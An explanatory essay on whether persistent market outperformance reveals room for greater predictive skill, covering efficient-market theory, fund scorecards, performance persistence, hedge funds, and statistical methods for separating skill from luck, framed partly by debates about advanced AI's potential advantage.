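# What persistent outperformance in financial markets shows about the headroom for skill

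## Market prices, trading skill and the question of headroom

Investors in a stock market compete to predict what companies' shares will be worth. Most professional stock pickers earn less for their clients than the clients would have earned by owning a share of the whole market, and those who do well in one period seldom do well in the next. Yet a few traders have beaten the market for decades, most notably the Medallion Fund of the American firm Renaissance Technologies. It is hard to see how anyone could keep winning for that long if prices are already about as good as predictions can be, but it is also hard to see why so many able and well-paid people fail if better predictions are possible.

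### How a trade uses up its own profit

Suppose a share sells for $10, and one trader finds out before anyone else that it is worth $12. Other people are offering 1,000 shares at each of four prices: $10, $10.50, $11 and $11.50. The trader buys them all. The gain is $2 a share on the first thousand, then $1.50, $1 and 50 cents, which makes $5,000. After that the cheapest share on offer costs $12, and the trader can make no more money from the knowledge. A second trader who reaches the same conclusion an hour later earns nothing from it, even if their analysis is far more careful.

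Trading also corrects prices that are too high. A trader who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later at a lower price. The selling pushes the price down. Economists use the term arbitrage for trading against a mispricing. Arbitrage earns a profit and moves the price toward its correct level, and the profit ends when the price gets there.

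In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of advanced AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he enjoyed Super Mario. The people who sell him the shares at $14.81 have heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance had heard of the game and the shares had been priced at a dollar, the first hedge fund to find out would have rushed to buy, driving the price up long before the uncle arrived. So only a few people can ever be in a position to predict prices well. If many could, they would trade on their predictions and take out billions of dollars until prices adjusted. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for exceptions: friends of theirs made good money by foreseeing how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices.

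All this depends on some conditions. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* names competition, fairly free entry and cheap information. The ability to bet against a price is arguably another. Without it, a price can be too high and still give nobody a way to profit. Nobody can short-sell a particular house, for example, so house prices in a town can stay too high for years even when some people foresee the fall.

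### Measuring an investor against the market

A benchmark is the index or passive portfolio that an investor's return is compared with, such as the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An active manager picks holdings to beat a benchmark, while a passive investor copies it. A fund's gross return is what it earns before fees, and its net return is what investors keep after fees.

A fund that holds riskier shares than the index should earn more in a good year even if its manager has no skill, so beating the index is not enough to show skill. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the same risks would have earned passively. Suppose cash earns 2% in a year, the index returns 8%, and a fund's holdings swing 1.2 times as far as the index does. An investor could have taken the same risk by putting 120% of her money into the index, borrowing the extra 20% at the cash rate, and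 earned 1.2 × 8 − 0.2 × 2 = 9.2%. If the fund makes 10% gross and charges 1.5%, its investors get 8.5% net, which is half a percentage point more than the index, but the fund's alpha is 0.8% before fees and −0.7% after them.

Michael Jensen applied this method to 115 mutual funds over the ten years from 1955 to 1964. Eugene Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, gives the results in stages, each adding back another layer of cost:

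| Costs added back to the funds' returns | Funds below the passive line | Average gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 of 115 | −14.6% |
| Sales charges | 72 of 115 | −8.9% |
| All published expenses | 58 of 115 | −2.5% |
| Estimated brokerage commissions as well | not given | +0.09% |

Before costs, the average fund did almost exactly as well as a mix of cash and the index with the same risk. Any knowledge the managers had did not earn enough to cover the cost of their research and trading.

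### The efficient-market hypothesis

Fama explained results like these by arguing that prices already "fully reflect" available information, so nobody can use it to earn alpha. This efficient-market hypothesis has three forms, which differ in the information they cover. In the weak form, prices reflect the history of past prices, so studying charts is useless. The semi-strong form adds obviously public information, such as earnings announcements and new share issues. The strong form covers all information, including private information.

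To make the idea testable, Fama wrote it as a condition on averages. Call the information at time t Φ, and let x be the difference between the next price and the price one would have expected given Φ:

x = p(t+1) − E[p(t+1) | Φ], with E[x | Φ] = 0.

Prices may jump sharply up or down, but the surprise is zero on average, and no trading rule that uses only Φ has an expected return above the normal return for its risk. The normal return depends on a theory of how the market rewards risk, so any test of efficiency is partly a test of that theory, and any estimate of alpha depends on it too.

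The evidence available in 1970 largely supported the weak form. Daily price changes tended slightly to continue in the same direction, and simple rules could exploit this, but the rules required so many trades that even the lowest commissions wiped out the profit. The evidence also largely supported the semi-strong form. Ray Ball and Phillip Brown had found that by the month in which a company announced its annual earnings, prices already reflected all but about 10 to 15% of the information in the announcement. Fama did not expect the strong form to be literally true, and he knew of two groups for whom it failed. These were company insiders and the specialists of the New York Stock Exchange, dealers who could see other people's unfilled orders. He thought the hypothesis was a good approximation for most investors.

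Two features of this definition matter for the question of skill. First, the three forms sort information by how widely people hold it, and have no separate category for someone who draws better conclusions from public information. Fama remarked that a fund's success could come from keener insight into public facts as easily as from private information, so Jensen's study was not strictly a test of the strong form. Second, E[x | Φ] = 0, taken literally, excludes every profitable rule based on Φ, including rules nobody has thought of, but economists can test only known rules.

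### Why averages are silent about the spread of skill

The near-zero in the last row of Jensen's results is less surprising given that the average actively managed dollar must earn the market return before costs, however skilled the managers are. The financial economist William Sharpe made this point in 1991 and called it the arithmetic of active management.

Suppose passive investors hold $60 billion of a $100 billion market, in the same proportions as the market itself, and active investors hold the other $40 billion. Over a year the market rises 10%, to $110 billion. The passive holdings also rise 10%, to $66 billion. That leaves $44 billion for the active investors, who have also earned 10%. If passive investing costs 0.1% a year and active investing costs 1%, the passive investors end up with 9.9% and the active ones with 9%, on average.

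The calculation uses nothing about ability. All the active managers might be equally good, each earning about 10%. Or one of them, with $1 billion, might be brilliant and earn 50%. Her extra gains come out of the other $39 billion, which then earns just under 9% before costs, and the average stays at 10%. Similarly, each game in a chess tournament splits one point between two players, so the average score is half a point a game whether the entrants are evenly matched or range from beginners to the former world champion Magnus Carlsen.

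Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, adds two qualifications. Sharpe counts as active everybody who is not strictly passive, including savers who chase fashionable shares, pension funds that trade to hedge their obligations and central banks that trade to manage a currency. These are noise traders in the broad sense, who trade for reasons unrelated to information about value. Informed managers can profit from them year after year without changing Sharpe's average, because winners and losers are in the same group. The arithmetic does not force an average over mutual funds alone, like Jensen's, to zero, so that average does show that the funds together were not taking much from everybody else.

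The second qualification is that passive investors also have to trade, because companies issue and buy back shares and indexes change their membership. When a share joins an index, the index funds all buy it at about the same time and push up the price, and an active manager who already owns the share can sell it to them. Active managers as a group can therefore slightly outperform passive ones before fees. Pedersen, who makes this argument, is a principal at the investment firm AQR and discloses that interest. The argument holds regardless of who makes it, but he leaves the size of the gain as an empirical question.

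### Depth and headroom

Since the average doesn't help, a term for the spread is useful. The depth of a contest is the number of distinguishable levels of skill in it, where players at each level reliably beat those at the level below. This is a working definition, as the game designer Raph Koster writes in *Depth and Design* that no good formal one exists. He also warns that a game with an enormous number of possible positions need not be deep.

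Chess comes closest to having a measurable depth. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game. A 200-point lead gives about 0.76, or roughly three points out of four, which is a fair reading of "reliably". In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an AI Impacts essay on the argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity, Katja Grace estimates the gap between the best and worst human players at roughly 2,000 points, or ten levels of 200 points. The figure is a rough guess, but its order of magnitude is enough to show what a deep contest looks like.

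Handicaps are another way to measure the same thing. A strong chess player can start without a rook and still beat most people, and the more pieces she can give up before the game becomes even, the larger the gap in skill. The market equivalent would be how much more a trader could pay per trade than her rivals, or how much later she could receive the news, and still make money.

Headroom is the distance between a given level of skill, such as that of a typical player or the best human, and the best possible performance. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom above a careful adult, because two careful adults always draw. Chess has a good deal above the best human, since the program Stockfish beats Carlsen. Nobody could have measured that gap by studying games between humans. Grace also points out that headroom can be small when a task is too hard, as well as when it is too easy. Weather is chaotic,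 so even a very capable AI probably could not forecast it much further ahead than people do. Share prices might be like that, because they depend on events that have not happened yet and on what other traders will think of them.

It is harder to see how much room for skill there is in markets than in chess, because a beginner can buy an index fund and earn the market return at almost no cost. The prices she pays already reflect the work of people who know far more than she does, whereas a beginner who plays Carlsen has to find her own moves and will lose. If weak chess players could claim a draw at any time, tournament results would show very little difference between players, but it would be wrong to conclude that chess has little room for skill.

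### The gap in skill and the money it earns

People arguing about markets tend to confuse three quantities. The first is the spread among traders, or how much better the best trader predicts than a typical one. The second is the headroom above the best trader, or the gap between that trader's predictions and the best possible predictions from the same information. The third is how much money can be made from either.

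The gap in skill between typical traders and the best can be much smaller than the headroom above the best, as an invented example shows. Suppose a share moves up or down by 1% each day, and traders bet $1,000 at a time on the direction. A typical trader is right 50% of the time, the best trader 51%, and the best possible method 55%. The best trader is then one percentage point above the typical one, with four points of headroom above her. Being right 51% of the time earns an average of 20 cents a bet. If each trade costs 20 cents, the best trader makes nothing on average, the same as someone with no skill who doesn't trade. The best possible method earns an average of $1 a bet, or 80 cents after costs. It would make an average of $80 a year from a hundred bets, or $800,000 from a million, provided the bets don't move the price.

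Because a small edge can earn a fortune and a real edge can earn nothing, profits are a poor guide to both the spread in skill among traders and the headroom that remains. The fact that hardly anyone beats the market implies that prices are nearly perfect only if somebody would have found any remaining errors. Nor does one fund's thirty-year winning record show that a great deal more remains to be found. The record is evidence of the spread among traders, and the fund may have been close to the limit the whole time.

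### Two readings of the same record

On one reading, competition has left little for extra skill to win. Jensen's fund managers were well paid and well connected and worked on the problem every day, yet they could not recover their costs. Those who beat the norm in one part of the decade did not tend to do so in another. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more general version of the argument. Anyone who knew substantially better than the market about most shares, most of the time, would get extremely rich extremely fast, and since nobody does, hardly anybody can know much better. Even Warren Buffett's gain of $12 billion in six years on Bank of America came from being right about one company among thousands. Another reason to expect little is that trading gains come largely from other traders.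 AI Impacts makes the point for zero-sum contests in general: a newcomer with superior ability can beat everyone there without increasing the total amount to be won. A trader good enough to take everyone's money would also soon run out of people willing to bet against her.

The other reading is that markets are hard to beat only for the people trying. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that we always assess a market's efficiency relative to somebody's intelligence, and suggested "relative efficiency" as a better name. A price is efficient relative to you if you cannot predict which way it will move on average. The same price may be inefficient relative to an insider or the smartest hedge fund managers. Economists do not claim that today's prices are efficient relative to a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's.

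The supplement to the book extends the idea beyond markets under the same name, though it suggests that "inexploitable" would have been a better word for economists to use, since a price can be hard to exploit without being wise or just. Carlsen's moves are efficient relative to an ordinary player, who should doubt her own judgment first when a move looks bad to her, but not relative to Stockfish. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of the errors in its estimates, and instrumentally efficient if you cannot think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it picks. Market prices are an example of epistemic efficiency only, since a price is an estimate and does not choose between plans.

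This second reading rightly limits Jensen's evidence to the kind of managers he studied. They were all human, had much the same training and worked from much the same data. If prices contained large errors that no such person could detect, his results would have been the same. But this shows only that such errors are possible, and the same argument could be made about any contest in which nobody has yet seen a better player. It gives no reason to think the undetected errors are large, or that correcting them would be profitable. Some writers claim, about far more than markets, that people already forecast about as well as anyone could. That claim faces the same objection, because the lack of a better forecaster so far shows only that it could be true.

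The records of ordinary managers cannot settle this, because both readings predict that such managers will fail to beat the market. Better evidence comes from traders whose methods were very unusual, and from what happened to their profits as their operations grew and others copied them. These cases are also the hardest to interpret, because among thousands of managers a few will have excellent records by luck.

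People who debate the power of advanced AI care how much headroom markets leave for skill, because markets are among the most competitive tests of prediction. If the best humans are already near the limit in markets, greater intelligence may bring less advantage in other competitive fields than many expect. If the limit is far off, people's long failure to do better is weak evidence about what a machine could do. One critic, commenting on Arbital's page, objects that few arguments about superintelligence rest on the threshold of efficiency, since a system could be dangerous while people still saw some of its mistakes.

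## How often fund managers beat the market, and whether they repeat it

Jensen's data ended in 1964. The best-known count today comes from S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500 and has published a scorecard of active funds since 2002. In 2025, 79% of American funds that invest in large companies earned less than the S&P 500 after fees, up from 65% in 2024. Ganti (2026), in *Measuring the Managers*, found that most of these funds beat the index in only three years out of 25. In the first half of 2026, the share that trailed fell to 67%, according to Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*.

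Fewer funds beat the market over longer periods. *Most stock-picking pros underperformed in 2025's market rollercoaster* (Ro, 2026) gives S&P's figures for three, five and twenty years, and the *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty) gives the ten-year figure.

| Period ending December 2025 | Large-company funds behind the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 79% |
| 3 years | 67% |
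| 5 years | 89% |
| 10 years | 86% |
| 20 years | 93% |

S&P earns money by licensing its indexes, so it gains when investors leave stock pickers for index funds. But its method is public, its fund data come from a University of Chicago database, and the research firm Morningstar gets similar results in a different way. Because nobody can buy an index itself, Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Year-End 2025* (Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara, 2026) compares active funds with real index funds, after the fees of both. Over ten years, 10% of active large-company funds survived and outperformed, against 14% in S&P's count.

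### What moves the yearly figures

The share of funds that trail their index can change a lot in a year without any change in the managers. In the first half of 2025, only 25% of funds that invest in mid-sized companies and 22% of small-company funds trailed, according to S&P's *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2025* (2025). A year later the figures were 74% and 69%. Large companies did better than small ones in the first period and worse in the second, which helped and then hurt the many small-company managers who also own a few larger companies.

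In a more extreme case, Edwards, Di Gioia and colleagues report in *SPIVA® Europe Scorecard* that every active Danish equity fund beat the index in 2025. The drug maker Novo Nordisk makes up a very large part of the Danish index, and its shares did badly that year. The funds probably won because they had a smaller share of their money in Novo Nordisk than the index did.

American managers have had the opposite problem, because a few very large companies have led the index. Suppose an index has five companies of equal size. Four rise 5% and the fifth rises 55%, so the index rises 15%. Someone who picks one of the five at random will trail the index four times out of five, even though such picks earn 15% on average. In a market like this one, a large majority of managers with no skill would trail the index by chance, rather than the half one might expect.

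### How closed funds count

Over twenty years many funds close, usually after poor results. If S&P looked only at surviving funds, it would leave out most of the failures, so it starts from the list of funds on sale at the beginning of the period. Edwards explains in *SPIVA By the Numbers* that a fund counts as a winner only if it survives to the end and beats the benchmark. Every other fund counts as a loser, including one that was ahead when its owner merged it into another fund.

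Counting closed funds as trailing matters more over longer periods. Swedroe reports in *Active Management's Persistent Failure* that, over twenty years, 95.0% of all American share funds trailed and only 47.3% survived. Thus 52.7% closed, 42.3% survived but trailed, and 5.0% survived and won. Even if we ignore the closed funds, only about 11% of the survivors won. Including them makes the record look somewhat worse than it was, but most managers lose either way.

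The average shortfall is less dramatic than the number of funds that fall short. Swedroe puts it at 2.59 percentage points a year when every fund counts equally, but 1.47 points when funds are weighted by assets. The average invested dollar therefore lagged by less than the average fund. Armour and colleagues likewise found that investors tend to choose cheaper and better funds. Over ten years, 31% of the cheapest fifth of funds beat their passive rivals, compared with 17% of the most expensive fifth.

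### Whether fees explain the shortfall

A manager might beat the market before fees but charge her clients more than the gain. Researchers can test this by adding the fees back, as Jensen did, or by looking at the accounts that investment firms run for large institutions, which can negotiate lower fees than ordinary savers. Ganti and colleagues do both in the institutional scorecard.

Fees explain only a small part of why most large-company funds trail the market. Over the ten years to 2025, 85.6% of mutual funds trailed the S&P 500 after fees and 77.9% before fees. For institutional accounts, the figures were 86.7% and 82.2%. Managers of these accounts report their own results, so any bias would probably make their performance look better than it was.

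Among funds that hold New York municipal debt, 83% trailed their benchmark after fees, but only 14% did before fees. Bond funds' returns are much closer together than those of share funds, so a small fee can move a bond fund from above the benchmark to below it.

The results before fees still count closed accounts as losers, which meaningfully affects the results for small companies. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows the share of winners among accounts that lasted the full ten years.

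| Institutional accounts over ten years, before fees | Trailed or closed | Survived | Survivors that beat the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 82% | 63% | 28% |
| Mid-sized companies | 66% | 61% | 56% |
| Small companies | 58% | 63% | 66% |

Two thirds of the surviving small-company accounts beat their index before fees. Part of this must be due to selection, since accounts that do badly are more likely to close. Part may come from owning larger companies, because the S&P 500 returned 14.8% a year over the decade and the small-company index 9.8%. The same gap would have hurt any large-company manager who bought shares in smaller companies. The mutual-fund figures still include trading costs, because S&P adds back only a fund's published expenses. So fees alone do not explain why most managers of large-company funds trail, but the rest of the shortfall cannot all be attributed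 to bad judgment.

### Whether winners repeat

A manager who beats the market once may have been lucky. If some managers are better than others and stay better, this year's winners should win again more often than they would by chance. This is called persistence, and S&P tests for it every year by ranking funds against others of the same kind.

One test of persistence is to take the top quarter of funds in one year and count how many stay in the top quarter in every later year. If rankings were random, each fund would have a one in four chance each year, so 6.25% (0.25²) of the original group would remain after two more years and about 0.4% (0.25⁴) after four.

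The latest results, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, look contradictory. Of the 173 large-company funds in the top quarter in 2023, 50 (29%) stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, compared with 11 expected by chance. But of the 164 in the top quarter in 2021, none stayed there through 2025.

Finding no survivors among the 164 funds is close to what chance predicts, which is 164 × 0.0039, or 0.64 of a fund. If rankings were purely random, there would be no survivors about 53% of the time. If the managers had enough skill to raise their chance of repeating from 25% to 30% a year, the expected number of survivors would be 1.3, and there would still be none about a quarter of the time. Because zero survivors is a plausible result in both cases, it is weak evidence about whether the managers had skill.

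Three of the 124 small-company funds stayed in the top quarter for all five years, when chance predicts about half a fund. Bond funds did better, with 7 of 137 lasting five years, when chance again predicts about half a fund. Ganti and colleagues note that the share was in single digits in every bond category. Steady differences in fees or in the riskiness of the bonds could produce the bond funds' result without any skill in picking bonds.

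A looser version of the test gives more useful numbers because more funds can pass it. It measures the share of funds in the top half in 2021 that stayed there every year through 2025. The share expected from chance alone is 6.25%.

| Type of fund | In the top half in 2021 | Stayed there through 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 334 | 4.5% |
| Companies of all sizes | 244 | 6.6% |
| Mid-sized companies | 122 | 8.2% |
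| Small companies | 246 | 9.8% |
| All American share funds | 1,010 | 7.9% |

In its summary, S&P emphasizes the first row, the only one below the chance level, and takes it as evidence of luck. The other rows are slightly above that level, and none of the gaps is large. Among small-company funds, 24 repeated, compared with the 15 expected by chance.

S&P also compares one five-year period with the next. If results were random, it would expect half of the top-half funds to finish in the top half again. Among large-company funds, only 39.6% did, but a quarter of the original top-half funds had closed or changed their style in the meantime, so they could not have repeated. Of those that remained, 53% finished in the top half again, close to the rate expected by chance.

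Even a real spread in skill would be hard to see in yearly rankings. Suppose the standard deviation of managers' skill is 1 percentage point of return a year, while that of luck is 5 points. After twenty years, a manager one point better than average would leave her clients 22% richer than an average manager's clients. But under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a fund in the top quarter one year would have only about a 27% chance of being there the next, compared with 25% from luck alone. If funds were ranked on five-year averages instead, the chance of repeating would rise to about 32%.

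### Styles that take turns

Luck cannot explain all of these results. None of the 164 large-company winners of 2021 stayed in the top quarter for the next two years, although chance would have left about ten. If the funds' results were independent, that would happen about once in 40,000 tries. Chance would also almost never produce the 50 repeaters from 2023. The funds' results must therefore be rising and falling together.

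The most likely reason is investment style. Growth managers buy companies whose profits they expect to rise quickly, and value managers buy shares that look cheap. S&P ranks both kinds together in its large-company category. Its figures for institutional accounts imply that growth managers earned about 32% a year in 2023 and 2024, and value managers about 15%. A growth fund near the top in 2023 therefore had a good chance of being there again in 2024, whether or not its manager chose well among growth companies, and 76% of the top funds of 2023 did repeat. In 2025 both kinds of manager averaged about 16%, and only 38% of the funds that had repeated in 2024 did so again.

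Fund rankings can also reverse because a different investment style starts to do better, even if managers do the same job as before. S&P's small-company growth index returned about 14% a year from 2016 to 2020, against 10% for its value index. Over the next five years, the value index returned 9% a year and the growth index 5.5%. Among small-company funds in the top quarter for the first period, 58% fell to the bottom quarter in the second, and fewer than 3% stayed at the top. None of the funds that started in the bottom quarter stayed there, and 31% rose to the top.

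So one has to remove the effect of style before treating either the 29% or a repeat rate below chance as evidence of whether managers have skill.

### Jensen, Carhart and the hot hand

The idea that good records are mostly luck is older than the scorecards. Ganti traces it to Alfred Cowles, who in 1933 tested the best forecasting records he could find and concluded that they were probably the result of chance. Jensen's study, published in 1968, put the question in the form economists still use. For each fund he fitted the equation

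R − r = α + β(M − r) + e,

where R is the fund's return, M the market's and r the return on cash. β measures how strongly the fund moves with the market, e is the part that averages out to zero, and α is alpha. Jensen's equation corrects for market risk but not for style.

By the early 1990s some researchers thought they had found persistence after all. Darryll Hendricks, Jayendu Patel and Richard Zeckhauser reported in 1993 that funds that had recently done well kept doing well for a while, a pattern they called "hot hands". The same year Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman described momentum, in which shares that have risen strongly over the past year tend to keep beating the market for some time.

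Carhart's *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997) showed that momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising, mostly explains why top-ranked funds tend to rank high again the next year. A fund reaches the top of the rankings because some of its shares rose sharply. It still owns many of them at the start of the next year, and momentum lifts them a little further, so the fund ranks high again even if its manager makes no good decisions that year. Momentum is a factor, a common source of return that a passive rule can capture. Anyone could have earned the same return, before costs, by following the rule "buy last year's risers".

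Carhart's equation extends Jensen's by adding the returns of three such rules:

R − r = α + β(M − r) + s·SIZE + h·VALUE + m·MOM + e.

SIZE is the return of small companies minus that of large ones, VALUE is the return of cheap shares minus that of expensive ones, and MOM is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. The coefficients s, h and m measure how much the fund behaves as if it followed each rule. Any return these terms explain no longer counts as alpha.

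Carhart used a sample that included closed funds and found that factors and costs explained almost all of the persistence. The only persistence he could not explain was among the worst funds, which continued to do badly. He also found that funds did not earn more by deliberately following a momentum strategy, so the winners seem mostly to have held rising shares by accident. He concluded that the results do not support the existence of skilled or informed managers.

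That conclusion depends on how skill is defined. A manager who discovered momentum by herself in 1970 would have known something valuable that nobody had published, but Carhart's equation would attribute her returns from it to the momentum factor, not to skill. As economists identify more factors, more of what managers do becomes a rule that others can copy. Swedroe gives this as one reason alpha has declined. He says that fewer than 2% of funds now have statistically significant alpha, compared with about 20% when the investment writer Charles Ellis examined the question decades ago.

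The persistence has since faded. Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, reproduced Carhart's result for 1963 to 1993 but found no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018, so an investor who read Carhart in 1997 and began buying the previous year's best funds would have gained little by it. In the later period, the styles that past winners favored earned less, the winners leaned less toward profitable styles, and they did worse than other investors in the same style.

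The evidence is mixed. Mateus, Mateus and Todorovic adjusted American funds' alphas for the funds' own benchmarks and for the results of similar funds, and the winners they picked this way continued to do well 36 months ahead. If that result holds up, standard methods may miss some skill because they compare managers with the wrong benchmark. *What Determines Fund Performance Persistence* (2019), a study of many countries, found that where fund industries are more competitive, winners are less likely to repeat and losers are more likely to stay losers. This fits the idea that rivals reduce a manager's advantage over time, though it doesn't show how large the advantage was. Investors also move money into winning funds, which may lower later returns even if the manager is as good as before.

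### Hedge funds and private equity

The best investors may not run mutual funds, because someone who can reliably beat the market can usually earn more at a hedge fund. These private funds for institutions and wealthy people charge higher fees and have more freedom to borrow and sell short. They are harder to study because they choose whether to report to the databases researchers use, and many stop reporting when they perform badly.

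Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and Roger Ibbotson (1999) studied offshore hedge funds from 1989 to 1995 and found almost no persistence in performance. Ravi Jagannathan, Alexey Malakhov and Dmitry Novikov (2010) later corrected for measurement error and for funds that drop out of the data, and compared each fund with others of its style. They found significant persistence among the best funds and little among the worst, the reverse of Carhart's pattern in mutual funds. We would expect this if a few hedge-fund managers have real skill, but the result depends on how well the corrections work.

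Private equity firms buy whole companies or invest in young ones, and raise a new fund every few years. Their performance persists when a firm whose last fund did well also does well with its next. Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar (2005) found strong persistence. In a working paper updated in 2020, Robert Harris, Tim Jenkinson, Kaplan and Rüdiger Stucke found it again using the funds' latest results. But investors must decide on the next fund before the previous one has finished. When the researchers used only the results available at that point, they found little or no persistence for funds that buy established companies, though it remained for venture capital funds, which back start-ups.

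A lasting record in venture capital may come from access to deals as well as from better prediction. Founders choose whose money to take, and a firm with famous successes gets offers that its rivals never see. An outsider who reaches the same judgment about a start-up often cannot invest in it, so the competition that would remove a stock picker's advantage is much weaker in venture capital.

LCH Investments, which itself invests in hedge funds, compiles an often-cited yearly list of the hedge fund managers who have made the most money for their clients. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn $115B In 2025*, the top 20 managers had made $969.8 billion after fees by the end of 2025. That was 41.0% of all the gains hedge funds had ever made, although these managers held only 16.6% of the industry's assets.

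LCH chooses the 20 names after seeing the results, and any list of past winners will have a large share of past gains, so the list is weaker evidence of a wide spread of skill than it looks. It also measures gains in dollars, which favors old and large firms, makes no allowance for risk, and compares decades of profits with one year's assets. For 2025 alone, the top 20 made $115.8 billion out of $543.0 billion, or 21% of the gains with 16.6% of the assets, a much smaller gap than in the cumulative figures.

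Some individual records are harder to attribute to luck. Institutional Investor's *D.E. Shaw Tops a 2024 Hedge Fund Ranking* reported that Citadel led the list at the end of 2024, with a return of 19.5% a year since 1990. Whether 34 years is long enough to show skill depends on how much the returns vary and how many funds were trying.

Bridgewater Associates, third on the latest list, has a much less even record. Its main fund, Pure Alpha II, bets on broad economic trends. It returned less than 3% a year between 2012 and 2024 and then 34% in 2025, its best year, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025*. Including 2025, the fund earned less than 5% a year over the whole period. Institutional Investor reported that the firm made $15.6 billion for its clients in 2025, about a fifth of the $79.1 billion it has made since it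 began.

Bridgewater's results in 2025, its best year, would on their own make it look like one of the best funds in the world, but an investor who judged it on the thirteen years to 2024 would probably have already left. It is also unclear whose skill the record reflects, because Nir Bar Dea became sole chief executive in 2023, replaced many people and cut the firm's assets under management to improve returns. The 34% return in 2025 may reflect those changes, or luck in a year when hedge funds in general did well.

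## Telling skill from luck in a trading record

Bridgewater had thirteen poor years and then an excellent one, which raises the question of how long a record must be before anyone can rule out luck. The answer depends on the size of a manager's alpha relative to its variation. If a fund's alpha averages 2% a year and in a typical year lands about 4 points above or below that, its information ratio is 2 divided by 4, or 0.5. Few professional managers sustain that ratio for long.

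Luck averages out over time, but slowly. The economist John Cochrane explains that if a fund's yearly results vary by σ, luck makes its average over T years vary by only σ/√T. After 16 years, the luck left in this fund's average is 4/√16, or 1 point. Dividing the average by the remaining luck gives the t-statistic:

t = average alpha ÷ (σ/√T) = information ratio × √T.

A manager with no skill has about a 2.3% chance of a t-statistic above 2, so researchers often treat luck as an unlikely explanation above that level. A manager with an information ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years to reach that level, because 0.5 × √16 = 2. With a ratio of 1 it takes four years, and with 0.25 it takes 64.

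Even after 16 years, a manager whose true ratio is 0.5 has only an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2, because bad luck is as likely as good. To have an 80% chance, she needs about 32 years, which is most of a career.

Checking a fund's results every day instead of every year hardly helps to tell skill from luck. Daily data give a better estimate of how much the fund's returns vary, but its average return still depends on its starting and final values. Making more independent bets does help, because good and bad luck on many small bets cancel out within the year, which raises the information ratio. A fund that makes thousands of unrelated trades a year, as Medallion does, can show skill much sooner than one that makes a single big bet every few years.

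### Picking the best record afterwards

The 16-year rule applies to a manager chosen before anyone knew her results, but people usually ask about a manager because her record is already famous. *Can Mutual Fund “Stars” Really Pick Stocks?* (Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a fund with an alpha of 10% a year over five years, which looks extremely impressive for a fund considered alone but less so for the best of 1,000 funds. A real example is the Schroder Ultra Fund, which returned 107% a year over the three years to 2001, the highest return among 6,000 funds.

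If p is the chance that one unskilled manager beats a given t-statistic, the chance that at least one of N independent unskilled managers does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. One unskilled manager has a 2.3% chance of beating a t-statistic of 2, so among a thousand, about 23 will do so, and the best will almost certainly be well above 2. The table shows the t-statistic that the best of N unskilled managers has only a 2.3% chance of beating, and how long a manager would need to trade to expect to reach it.

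| Managers compared | t-statistic needed | Years at a ratio of 0.5 | Years at a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 32 | 8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 49 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 66 | 17 |
| 3,156 | 4.3 | 75 | 19 |

The last row uses the number of American funds in one of the best-known studies of this question. Hardly any manager works for 75 years, so a stock picker with an information ratio of 0.5 could be skilled for her whole career and never stand out from her luckiest rivals.

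Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, used real fund data to measure how well the best of many funds can appear to do by luck alone. They took up to 186 funds over the five years from 1984 to 1988, removed all alpha from their returns and drew new histories at random. The best fund's t-statistic averaged between 2.67 and 3.06, depending on how complete the data were. A manager with a true information ratio of 0.75 has an expected t-statistic of only 1.7 after five years. The top fund in a five-year ranking is therefore often just lucky, even when some of the funds below it have real skill.

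One remedy is to choose the manager first and count only her later returns. Someone who picks a manager today and judges her on the next 16 years can use the usual t-statistic threshold of 2. Tests of persistence, like Carhart's, also judge funds on later returns, but they usually rank the funds on a year or a few years of returns. Fama and French (2010) object in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* that such rankings are mostly noise.

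### Building a world without skill

The table above assumes that funds' results are independent and follow a bell curve, and neither is true. Kosowski and colleagues found that the alphas of about half the funds did not fit a bell curve. Some managers hold a few large positions, and some take far more risk than others. To avoid assuming a shape for luck, researchers can estimate it from the funds' own returns, using a method called the bootstrap. It works as follows:

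1. Fit Carhart's equation to each fund's monthly returns. This splits each return into alpha, the part due to factors, and a remainder that averages zero.
2. Subtract the alpha. The result is an imaginary fund with the same risks and the same swings as the real one, but no ability to beat its benchmark.
3. Create a new history for this fund by drawing months at random and putting each back after drawing it, so that some months come up twice and others never.
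4. Fit the equation to the new history. The true alpha is zero, so any alpha that appears is luck.
5. Do the same for every fund, rank the funds by t-statistic, and write down the best, the 95th percentile and so on.
6. Repeat thousands of times, and see how often the imaginary funds do as well as the real ones.

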